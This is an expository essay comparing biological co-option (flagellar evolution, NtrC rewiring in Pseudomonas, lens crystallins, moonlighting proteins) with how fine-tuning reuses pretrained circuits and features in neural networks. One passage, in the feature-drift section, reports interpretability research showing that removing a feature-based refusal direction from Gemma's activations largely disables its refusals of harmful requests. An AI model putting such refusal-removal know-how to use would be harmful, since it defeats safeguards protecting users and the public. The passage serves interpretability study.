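If Abby and Rocha are right, the injectisome evolved from the flagellum, so it is a good case of co-option but cannot be the flagellum's ancestor. Treating it as the ancestor would reverse the order, as Darwin did when he proposed that lungs evolved from swimbladders.

The reply's general point still holds, because a subset of the flagellum's parts can be useful without the rest. Some of the evidence comes from flagella themselves. *Campylobacter jejuni* uses its flagellar apparatus to export proteins that help it cause disease. *Buchnera*, which lives inside insects and does not swim, has kept little more than the base of the flagellum, and biologists have proposed that it uses the base to secrete proteins. These cases count against any general rule that an incomplete flagellum is useless. They are weaker evidence about the flagellum's precursors, because a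 flagellum that has lost parts still has components shaped by a long period of selection, which a half-built one would lack.

The injectisome can no longer serve as the known precursor in the co-option reply, because the tree of ATPases indicates that the last common ancestor of today's flagella and injectisomes was a flagellum. An older secretion system could have come before that flagellum and left no other descendants, so Matzke's first stages remain possible, but the injectisome is now only an analogy for them. In Abby and Rocha's own scenario, the export apparatus originally evolved to build flagella. The ATPase does belong to a wider family of enzymes with other functions, so at least one part of the flagellum has relatives that were never involved in swimming, though how the parts came together is much less certain.

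Behe's critics can refute his argument without that history, but they need it to explain the flagellum. The second task is harder, and the evidence for each should be kept separate.

### Replacing a missing regulator

Researchers cannot rerun the origin of the flagellum, but they can remove an essential part and see whether bacteria evolve a replacement. Taylor, Mulley and colleagues (2015) did this with the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*. The bacterium needs FleQ, a regulator protein, to switch on the genes for its flagellum. They deleted the gene for FleQ in a strain that also could not make a slippery substance on which the bacteria can otherwise slide, so it had no other way to move.

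They placed these bacteria at the centre of plates of soft agar, a jelly containing nutrients. The bacteria soon used up the food around them, and any mutant that could move would reach more. Within 96 hours, a slowly spreading mutant had appeared, followed by a faster one. The faster mutant had flagella. The researchers detected none on the slower one, though its flagellar genes were partly active again.

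Both mutations were in the system that controls nitrogen uptake. When nitrogen is scarce, a protein called NtrB attaches a phosphate group to a second protein, NtrC, which then switches on genes for taking up and using nitrogen. NtrC is a distant relative of FleQ. The two descend from a single ancestral gene that was duplicated, and 30 percent of their amino acids are identical.

In the slow mutant, a change to one amino acid of NtrB had apparently made the protein permanently overactive. The cell filled with active NtrC, and some of it switched on the flagellar genes. The fast mutant had a second change, in the part of NtrC that binds to DNA, which made the flagellar genes even more active and the nitrogen genes less active. On microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, the gene for flagellin was about 128 times less active in the starting strain than in normal bacteria.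 It was 1.7 times less active than normal in the slow mutant and 3.6 times more active than normal in the fast mutant. With a second method, the initial drop was much smaller, but the order of the three strains was the same.

Other populations, including some of a second strain, evolved in much the same way. Some began with a mutation in a different nitrogen gene that also seems to overactivate NtrC, but the fast mutants the team sequenced all had a change in NtrC itself. One of these changes appeared four times. Another mutation removed NtrC's entire DNA-binding region, so NtrC may be able to activate the flagellar genes in more than one way.

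The bacteria regained motility, but their control of nitrogen worsened. Both mutants grew faster than their ancestor in a rich broth, but poorly when ammonium was their only source of nitrogen, probably because they took up toxic amounts of it. Taylor and colleagues also think that the flagellum and nitrogen uptake no longer responded properly to the environment. In a later doctoral thesis at the University of Reading, Altamirano found that motility took an average of 5.53 days to return on ammonium, compared with 2.88 days on glutamine, another source of nitrogen.

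The experiment shows that a system can stop working when it loses a part, as Behe's definition requires, and work again after small changes to a part with a different job. Each of the two mutations improved motility, so selection could favour them one at a time. The experiment does not show a flagellum evolving from nothing, since every gene for building one was still there and only the switch that turns those genes on was missing.

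This case passes all three tests for a claim of reuse. NtrC was present before the experiment began. When Taylor and colleagues sequenced the first slow and fast mutants, they found only three differences from the published genome in the 6.7 million positions they could read, and one lay between genes and probably had no effect. The rescued motility also depends on the nitrogen system. Shepherd, Pierce and Taylor (2023), in *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, found that deleting NtrC from a slow mutant abolished its motility and that putting NtrC back restored motility. NtrC also barely changed, differing from the original by a single amino acid in most of the fast mutants.

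### Why the same regulator every time

*P. fluorescens* has 22 regulators in the family that includes FleQ and NtrC, and several are more similar to FleQ than NtrC is. Taylor and colleagues suggested in a commentary on their experiment, *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks*, that NtrC succeeded because the cells were starving. Starving cells run short of nitrogen, so their NtrC would already be active.

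Shepherd and colleagues looked for the reason by deleting NtrC as well as FleQ. Only 9.4 percent of 160 populations regained motility within six weeks, compared with all 22 populations that still had NtrC. Those that did took 18.7 days on average, instead of 4.2. These populations had recruited another member of the family, a little-studied regulator called PFLU1132, again through a mutation in the protein that activates it. The most common of these mutants swam less than a third as far as the usual NtrB mutant. When the researchers deleted PFLU1132 too, none of 192 populations recovered.

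From this comparison, Shepherd and colleagues identified three things that make a regulator easy to recruit. It must already be slightly able to act on the new genes, it must become highly active, and the cell must make a lot of it. Once a regulator occupies its usual sites on the DNA, the surplus can bind elsewhere. NtrC has an advantage because it increases its own production, so one mutation can make it both more active and more abundant, whereas PFLU1132 needed separate mutations for the two. The first step also seems to have been less precise than it looked in 2015, when the commentary reported no activation beyond the nitrogen and flagellar genes. Shepherd and colleagues found that 70 percent of the genes controlled by this family of regulators had become more active.

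*Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* (Taylor and Rice, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the researchers artificially raised the production of other regulators in the family. Six more could then evolve to restore motility. Neither overall similarity to FleQ nor similarity in the DNA-binding region predicted that NtrC and PFLU1132 would be recruited first. A regulator's weak effects on other genes, like the unselected abilities in Barve and Wagner's metabolic networks, can exist without having been selected for. Whether they become useful depends on how easily mutation can strengthen them.

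Some of the repeatability arises because one position in the gene for NtrB mutates unusually often. *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution* (2021) reports that changes to the surrounding DNA can create or remove this hotspot without altering the protein. *Transient mutation bias increases the predictability of evolution* (2023) used strains with a weakened hotspot, in which rarer routes to motility had appeared. Repeated recruitment of the same part therefore doesn't always mean it was the best one available.

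In all these experiments, selection strongly favoured motility, and the bacteria had little need for nitrogen control. Taylor and Rice consider it an open question what happens when a recruited regulator's old function still matters for survival. In nitrogen-poor soil, co-opting NtrC might do more harm than good unless the bacteria could first evolve a way to separate its two roles.

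## What fine-tuning does to pretrained circuits

A single mutation could recruit NtrC because the protein already had a weak effect on the flagellar genes. Similarly, gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, tends to reuse existing parts because a small change helps more when it connects to something that already works.

### Why gradient descent favours existing parts

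A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is uv, where u stands for a part that detects something and v for the connection from that part to the output. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². If training follows the gradient continuously, the weights change at the rates

du/dt = (1 − uv)v and dv/dt = (1 − uv)u.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other's size. Suppose pretraining has left u at 1 and we hold it there, while v starts at 0. Then dv/dt = 1 − v, so v = 1 − e⁻ᵗ, and the output reaches one half at t = ln 2, or about 0.69.

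If both weights instead start at 0.01, they stay equal, and the output y = uv follows the logistic equation dy/dt = 2y(1 − y). The output starts at 0.0001 and at first grows 5,000 times more slowly than in the pretrained case. It reaches one half at t = ½ ln 9,999, or about 4.6. Most of this time passes while both weights are tiny, because each weight's growth rate depends on the size of the other.

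Real networks contain old, pretrained parts and new parts side by side, and these compete to reduce the same error. Let the output be v₁ + u₂v₂, where v₁ starts at 0 and connects to a pretrained part fixed at 1, while u₂ and v₂ both start at 0.01. The same error drives all three weights, so u₂ = v₂ = 0.01 exp(v₁) throughout training. When the output reaches its target of 1, the new weights are only about 0.027, and their product supplies less than 0.1 percent of the output. The old part has removed the error that would have trained the new one. If the old part could supply only half the target output, the remaining error would keep the new part growing.

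The toy model assumes that the pretrained part detects the right thing and has no earlier function that the change could damage. It also holds u fixed. If u can train too, the output reaches one half slightly sooner, at about 0.60, and u ends at 1.27, so training modifies the reused part even in this tiny network. The advantage also depends on the new weights starting near zero. If both started at 0.5, the output would begin at a quarter and reach one half after only 0.55.

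Theorists have studied a larger version, the diagonal linear network, where weights multiply in this way for every input. Declèves and Boursier (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, show that fine-tuning can need fewer examples when pretraining has already picked out relevant inputs. If the pretrained weights also have the right signs, fine-tuning needs about as few examples as a statistical method that uses the same information explicitly. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, finds four regimes that differ in how well the network can reuse old features and learn new ones. The regime depends on the sizes of the initial weights. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse its features and refine them.

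### Circuits that survive fine-tuning

Language models are far more complicated than these networks, so researchers have to look for reuse directly. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues did so in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. Their prompts described objects in seven lettered boxes, then asked what one box contained. The pretrained model Llama-7B answered correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance.

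They searched for the circuit among the model's attention heads, which move information from one token to another. They replaced the signal on one path between components with the signal from a scrambled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They repeated this and discarded heads that contributed little, which left 72.

The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. In Vicuna, fine-tuned on conversations, the circuit scored 65 percent and the full model 67. Two models fine-tuned on arithmetic had improved to 82 percent, and the circuit alone scored 73 percent in one and 72 in the other. The circuit therefore recovered 88 to 97 percent of the fine-tuned models' performance, while random circuits of the same size scored almost nothing.

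The heads also kept their roles. Some find the position of the statement about the right box, others pass that position on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model. This would be unlikely to work if fine-tuning had built a different mechanism that encoded information differently.

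Fine-tuning did add to the circuit, though: a new search in the arithmetic-tuned models found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more with the same kinds of function. The study covers only one task and checks only attention heads, so it could have missed changes in the MLP half of each layer.

Researchers have to infer what mechanism a language model used before fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this by compiling a known program into a network's weights. One program counted the occurrences of a certain letter in a string, and they then fine-tuned the network to count a different letter. They also trained small networks on artificial grammars.

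When the old ability was relevant to the new task, fine-tuning usually left it intact and added a small transformation, called a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the network now computes g(f(x)). In some of the fine-tuning data, the second letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the first, so a network could find the second letter's count by counting the first letter and adding a constant. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training a little more on the original task, often restored the old behaviour, so a fine-tuned network can appear to have lost an ability that it still has.

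In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili followed a circuit through much longer training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that has not been repeated, Tom. Before fine-tuning, some of the model's attention heads detect the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

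The model's performance, measured as the difference between its raw scores for the right and wrong names, rose from 6.3 after one pass through the training data to 26.8 after 100. Heads that were not in the original circuit supplied about a fifth of the circuit's score after three passes, but less than 2 percent after 100. These new heads copied mechanisms that were already there. The old heads became stronger, including some that lower the right answer's score.

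Fine-tuning changed the role of one head. The original circuit has backup heads, which copy the name only if researchers disable the name movers. After three passes, one backup head had become an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the score had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. This is a small change of function, since the head could already copy the name.

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended in a random name. The name movers lost their ability to copy, and most of the damage was in the original circuit. After a few passes through correct sentences, the model relearned the original mechanism. Even when training destroys a mechanism, the remaining structure may make that mechanism the easiest solution to relearn.

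### Old autoencoders on new models

Researchers can test whether a chat model reuses features from its base model (the model before post-training) by applying a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model to the chat model. The autoencoder usually still works, though it should fail if fine-tuning had replaced the base model's features. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that replacing the real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma-2-2b and by 0.886 in the chat version.

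For other Gemma models, *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that autoencoders trained on the base model did almost as well on this measure as those trained on the chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the result to a diffusion language model, which produces text by filling in masked tokens. The base model's autoencoder matched one trained on the fine-tuned model except at the deepest layer.

One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes most activations only slightly. The test is also lenient, because the Gemma-2-2b figures come from ordinary web text, where a chat model has little occasion to act like an assistant, and because features that seldom affect the next token have little effect on prediction loss. *Gemma Scope* therefore guesses that fine-tuning mostly changes the strengths of old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the loss.

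*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did find a gap in a more specific test, which examined the direction that controls whether a Gemma chat model refuses a harmful request. The base autoencoder reconstructed this direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Further training the autoencoder on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98.

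A good reconstruction is not conclusive evidence of reuse, because an autoencoder with tens of thousands of directions can approximate a new direction by combining old ones, whether or not the network uses those features.

### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that a chat model behaves differently from its base model because the same features persist but become active under different conditions. They trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. They then applied these autoencoders to the corresponding chat models, whose post-training had included reinforcement learning as well as supervised examples.

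Galichin and colleagues measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Moving from web text to chat text raised it by about 5 percent, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only 2 or 3 percent, so most of the increase came from the change of text. The Qwen autoencoders' reconstructions hardly got worse, which they attribute to the conversations in the base models' training data.

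Galichin and colleagues next took the 13 to 17 percent of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most. For these, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. This overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, that means about 18 to 67 shared features. They conclude that the two models draw on the same set of features, but that fine-tuning changes which ones are active.

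The overlap figures alone can't establish this. Overlap would also be low if the autoencoder approximated a new direction with a mixture of old features. Small shifts in the activations may lower it too. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined an instruction-tuned Gemma model after further fine-tuning on a reasoning task. Activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but their feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.557. Features switch on at a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can change which ones are active.

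Galichin and colleagues found better evidence by studying refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They selected the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. The match was poor, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, but removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as low as removing the refusal direction itself. Adding the combined direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

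The researchers repeated the procedure with the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model. Only five of these were also in the first set. Removing their combined direction left about 70 percent of responses safe, and adding it produced refusals less than 5 percent of the time. So features the base autoencoder had already identified can produce refusal, but few of them were among those that responded most to harmful requests before fine-tuning.

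Feature drift complicates the first test of reuse, which required a feature to respond to the same inputs in both models. When a feature drifts, its direction stays the same but different inputs activate it. A fairer test would be to check whether steering with the direction has the same effect on the output of both models. The flagellar genes in the *Pseudomonas* experiment are a reasonable comparison, since they still built a flagellum after NtrC took over their regulation.

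### Where fine-tuning changes more

Most of the circuits described so far came from models that could already do the task reasonably well. GPT-2 small gets about 98 percent of the repeated-name problems right without fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tasks favour reuse, because fine-tuning only has to strengthen a mechanism that already works. They chose mathematical tasks that the pretrained models did badly on, such as adding numbers, continuing sequences and finding least common multiples.

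Wang and colleagues treated a model as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. At successive stages of fine-tuning, they estimated how much each edge affected the answer and kept the top 5 percent as the circuit. In the three tasks they compared most closely, the rate of change was two to three times higher for edges than for nodes. Most of the altered edges were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers changed little.

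This contradicts the view that fine-tuning only strengthens a circuit or adds a few heads to it, but it is compatible with co-option. If fine-tuning reused old components for a different job, we would expect them to have new connections. The comparison also makes nodes look stable, because a node remains in the circuit as long as any one of its important edges does. A component might also stay in the circuit but compute something different, which a count of nodes would miss.

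The strongest evidence against reuse comes from CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, then applied an autoencoder trained on the original network to the fine-tuned one. The fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.22 to 1.28, where anything above 1 is worse than always guessing the average. The overlap in active features was only 0.19, which Morelli and colleagues describe as the erasure of about 80 percent of the concepts.

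"Erasure" overstates what they measured. The overlap compares the features active for the same image before and after fine-tuning, and the autoencoder allows only 16 active features at a time. A feature that is no longer active for one image may still be active for another. Galichin and colleagues found equally low overlaps and interpreted them as drift. CLIP differs because reconstruction also failed, which shows that the old features no longer describe its activations.

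The autoencoder's failure doesn't prove that the concepts are gone. It would also fail if fine-tuning had only rotated the whole activation space, leaving every concept intact. Morelli and colleagues found that a similarity measure unaffected by rotation fell from 1 to 0.40, which partly rules this out. But stretching the space can also lower this measure, and a stretched space can hold the same information.

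CLIP's performance also suggests that much survived fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues cite another group's earlier results, in which ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced average accuracy on four other image collections only from 86.7 to 83.1 percent, even though the category labels still came from CLIP's original text network. Those collections mostly show everyday objects and animals, so fine-tuning could have done more damage to less common concepts.

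The reorganisation was also unnecessary, because the old features were enough to learn the task. Morelli and colleagues added a penalty for moving the activations away from their original values. Overlap rose to 0.67, the autoencoder worked almost as well as before, and accuracy on ImageNet was 82.8 percent, compared with 81.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. A second penalty, which discouraged the use of previously inactive features, raised overlap to 0.78 and accuracy to 82.9 percent.

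### What may separate the cases

A model's prior ability at a task is probably part of the explanation. In the toy network, a new part grows only while the old one leaves some error uncorrected. This fits the contrast between the repeated-name task and the mathematics tasks that Wang and colleagues used. But prior ability can't explain the result for CLIP, which classified 68.3 percent of ImageNet correctly before any fine-tuning and could have improved with mostly the same features.

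The amount of training may also matter. Morelli and colleagues made ten passes through more than a million ImageNet training images, whereas most of Chopra's runs used 2,000 examples. But GPT-2 small kept its circuit through 100 passes, so training on a narrow task for a long time doesn't necessarily replace a mechanism.

Chat models and CLIP also differ in whether fine-tuning preserves the old function. A chat model still predicts text with the same vocabulary after fine-tuning, so its later layers still need many of the old features. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP replaces caption matching with classification and trains a new classifier alongside the image network, so nothing in the loss protects the old features. Similarly, little protected nitrogen control in the *Pseudomonas* experiment. When researchers fine-tuned CLIP with its original caption-matching loss, average accuracy on the four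 other collections was 85.0 percent, compared with 83.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference is in the expected direction, but Morelli and colleagues did not measure feature overlap for the caption-matching method.

Some of the apparent difference between chat models and CLIP may also be a difference between middle and final layers. Galichin and colleagues examined layers between about 35 and 75 percent of the way through their models, while Morelli and colleagues examined CLIP's final output. In Chopra's model the late layer changed most, and the diffusion model's base autoencoder failed only at the deepest layer.

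Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning one model on tasks it initially does well and tasks it initially does badly, with equal amounts of training, and comparing the same layers with and without a penalty for losing the old function. They would also need to train a new autoencoder on each fine-tuned model and match its directions to the old ones, because an autoencoder from the base model can show that its features no longer fit, but not what has replaced them.

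## One part with several jobs in proteins and in networks

When NtrC took over the flagellar genes in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the bacteria lost much of their control over nitrogen because one protein now had two jobs. Many proteins in the lens of the eye also have two jobs, and some have done both for a very long time.

### Enzymes in the lens

A lens bends light because its cells contain a great deal of protein, at a concentration that changes gradually from the centre to the edge. Crystallins make up 80 to 90 percent of the water-soluble protein. Biologists generally considered them inert building material specialised for the lens, as Piatigorsky recounts in *Gene Sharing in Lens and Cornea* (1998).

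The variety of crystallins didn't fit this view well. Nearly all vertebrate lenses contain alpha-crystallins and beta/gamma-crystallins, but some animals also have entirely different ones. Birds and reptiles have delta-crystallin, and ducks and crocodiles also have epsilon-crystallin. In 1982 Ingolia and Craig found that alpha-crystallins are related to the small heat-shock proteins of fruit flies, which protect cells from heat and other stresses. In 1987 computer searches matched several of the rarer crystallins to enzymes.

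The simplest case is epsilon-crystallin, which matches lactate dehydrogenase B, an enzyme that heart muscle uses to get energy from sugar. According to the book chapter *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins*, fragments of the protein from a duck's heart and a duck's lens were identical, except for two amino acids that had changed with age in the lens. *The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase as a structural protein* (1987) reported that the lens protein still worked as an enzyme. In *Duck lens epsilon-crystallin and lactate dehydrogenase B4 are identical*, Hendriks, Mulders and colleagues (1988) found only one gene for both proteins in the duck, rather than two nearly identical ones, and it was far more active in the lens than an ordinary enzyme gene would be.

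Human lenses also reuse existing proteins. Our alpha-crystallins are small heat-shock proteins, and Wistow (2012) reports in *The human crystallin gene families* that the developing lens uses the enzyme betaine-homocysteine methyltransferase as a crystallin.

### Gene sharing in ducks and chickens

Delta-crystallin, a protein abundant in the eye lenses of almost all birds, resembles argininosuccinate lyase (ASL), an enzyme that helps mammals turn waste nitrogen into urea. Researchers published sequences for the chicken crystallin and the yeast enzyme at about the same time, but nobody noticed the similarity until the human enzyme's sequence was available in a database.

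Chickens and ducks have two adjacent delta-crystallin genes. The delta-2 gene makes working ASL, while the delta-1 gene makes a protein with no detectable enzyme activity, even though the two proteins are 94 percent identical in the duck. A chicken's lens contains mostly delta-1, so the chicken seemed to have one gene for the enzyme and another for the lens.

In *Gene sharing by delta-crystallin and argininosuccinate lyase*, Piatigorsky, O'Brien and colleagues (1988) found that duck delta-crystallin has very high argininosuccinate lyase activity. Crude extract from a duck's lens had a quarter of the activity of the purified human enzyme. Later work showed that the embryonic duck lens makes about as much delta-2 as delta-1, and that the two proteins join in every combination to form four-part molecules. Delta-2 is therefore both an enzyme and a structural protein of the duck's lens.

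Piatigorsky and Graeme Wistow called this "gene sharing". One gene makes a protein that works as an enzyme at low concentrations in many tissues and bends light at high concentrations in the lens. A change in how strongly a tissue expresses the gene is enough to add the second function, and the gene may or may not be duplicated later. Biologists had generally assumed that a protein could take on a new role only after gene duplication, which leaves a spare copy that can change while the original does the old job.

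Since delta-crystallin now has two genes, Piatigorsky had to argue that recruitment came before duplication. He gave three reasons. Both genes are equally active in the duck's lens. In the chicken, delta-2 is less active than delta-1, but still more active in the embryonic lens than in any other tissue examined. Both chicken genes also contain an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity, and the two enhancers work equally well in lens cells. We would expect all this if a single ancestral gene became highly active in the lens and then duplicated along with its enhancer.

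The argument from the enhancer is the weakest of the three. *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins* reports that the neighbouring genes seem to have repeatedly copied stretches of DNA from each other, so one could have acquired its enhancer from the other after the duplication. Evidence from other species also supports this order. The ostrich, a distant relative of the duck, also has high ASL activity in its lens. In the tuatara, a reptile from an ancient lineage, the delta-crystallin fragments that researchers sequenced all seemed to come from one protein, which was more like delta-2 than delta-1.

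Other crystallins may have evolved in the opposite order, with the gene duplicating before one copy took on a role in the lens. In elephant shrews, for example, one copy of the gene for the enzyme aldehyde dehydrogenase serves the lens, while another is the main copy in the liver. The S-crystallins of squid and octopus may also have followed this order. They evolved from the enzyme glutathione S-transferase and have mostly lost its activity. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Structure of a Highly Active Cephalopod S-crystallin Mutant*, restored activity to an octopus S-crystallin with four mutations.

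### The cost of two jobs

Epsilon-crystallin, a lactate dehydrogenase that also serves as a lens protein, shows how a second job can affect the first. Lactate dehydrogenases throughout the vertebrates have the same two amino acids, asparagine and phenylalanine, at positions 114 and 118, but most species that use the enzyme as a crystallin have glycine there instead. Replacing the phenylalanine, which forms a bump on the protein's surface, leaves a flat patch that probably makes the molecules less likely to stick together in a crowded lens. The duck has only one gene for this protein, so the enzyme in its heart has the altered surface too.

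Chimney swifts and Anna's hummingbirds have plenty of epsilon-crystallin but have kept the usual amino acids in it. Both birds use energy very quickly, so even a slightly worse enzyme might harm them. They also have unusually little delta-crystallin, and researchers detected none in the swift. One explanation is that the unaltered enzyme interacts badly with delta-crystallin, so these birds evolved to have less delta-crystallin instead of a changed enzyme. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two species in the same order of birds.

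Biologists call it adaptive conflict when a change that improves one function of a protein worsens another. Gene duplication is one way to resolve this conflict.

The benefit of epsilon-crystallin to the lens is less clear. The protein may reduce glare, because it binds NADH, a molecule that absorbs ultraviolet light. Most birds that use it hunt over water or feed in bright light, which fits this idea, but nobody has tested it directly. If the idea is right, the lens benefits from the enzyme's old ability to bind NADH as well as from its bulk.

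### Moonlighting proteins

Crystallins that still work as enzymes are moonlighting proteins, a term Jeffery introduced in 1999. A moonlighting protein is a single chain of amino acids that performs two or more unrelated functions. *Moonlighting Proteins at the Candidal Cell Surface* excludes proteins whose extra functions come from fused genes or from different ways of splicing a gene's RNA, as well as enzymes that merely act on more than one substance.

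*Moonlighting Proteins in the Fuzzy Logic of Cellular Metabolism* gives an example from outside the eye. Aconitase is an enzyme that processes citrate with the help of a cluster of iron and sulfur atoms. When the cell runs short of iron, aconitase loses the cluster and changes shape, exposing a surface that binds RNA. In this form, it causes the cell to make more of the proteins that take up iron. Unlike lactate dehydrogenase in ducks, which does its two jobs in different tissues, aconitase can switch jobs within a single cell.

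The term "moonlighting" describes a protein's current functions, not which came first. We know the order for lactate dehydrogenase, which was an enzyme long before it served as a crystallin in any lens.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The individual units of a neural network, called neurons, often seem to have several jobs too. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions.

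In a space with n dimensions, only n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but when n is large, there is room for far more that are almost at right angles. If features use these directions, each one slightly disturbs the readings of the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this interference and argue that a network can tolerate it when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

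Three features in a plane are enough to show how this works. Let their directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two is cos 120°, or −½. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activation vector is h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃, and the readout of the first feature is

h·d₁ = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃.

Raising one feature by 1 therefore lowers the readout of each of the others by ½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, then gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

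The threshold can't correct the readouts when several features are active. With the first two at strength 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and 0, so both features seem half as strong as they are. With all three at strength 1, the directions cancel and every readout is zero.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently present, at strength 1, with probability p. A network could give two features perpendicular directions and leave out the third. It would miss the third feature every time it occurred, for an average squared error of p. The triangle makes no error when one feature is present, an error of ½ when two are, and an error of 3 when all three are. Its average error is

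½ · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p),

which is less than p whenever p is below about 0.46. If each feature is present 5 percent of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the perpendicular arrangement.

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces similar arrangements. They trained a small network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

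Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons unavoidable. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, the first neuron's value changes with all three features. But polysemantic neurons can also form without superposition. For example, two features in two dimensions can have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that chance overlaps in a network's random initial weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features.

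The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't prove that there is superposition either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is none.

### Sharing a molecule and sharing dimensions

Crystallins and superposed features both tie functions together, so changing one can harm another. In the triangle, suppose that only the second feature is active and a researcher removes the first feature's direction from the activations. The second feature's readout falls from 1 to ¾, even though the first feature was inactive, because the two directions overlap. Adding the first direction at strength 1 instead would lower the readout to ½. Steering a real network can have side effects for the same reason, though they are usually smaller because most of its directions overlap much less.

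In the lens, the same molecule does both jobs. A duck can make much more lactate dehydrogenase in its lens than in its heart without altering the enzyme in the heart. The jobs conflict when a mutation changes the molecule itself. Superposed features, by contrast, share a space but each have their own direction. Sparsity partly prevents interference between them because sparse features are seldom active together, much as separate tissues reduce conflict between a crystallin's jobs.

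Proteins and neurons with several jobs can also differ in their histories. A crystallin like the duck's had another job before it bent light, so it is an exaptation for bending light. In the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, all five features formed during the same training from random weights, and none took over a part that another had used. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not evidence of co-option. Fine-tuning could add a new feature among old ones, and comparing the model with its saved pretrained version would reveal this. But adding a new feature to an occupied space is different from putting an old feature to a new use.

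### Circuits that serve two tasks

A circuit that performs the same operation for two tasks is a closer counterpart to gene sharing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 Medium. One task was the repeated-name problem that Chhabra and colleagues used with GPT-2 small. In the other, the model had to name the colour of an object, such as the pencil in a prompt that mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

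The model solves the two tasks in much the same way. Some attention heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. In the name task, a group of "inhibition heads" steers the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, a different group steers them towards the right colour. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, or 78 percent.

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they suppressed all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they did in the name task. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and the later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, because two tasks can depend on the same head for different reasons.

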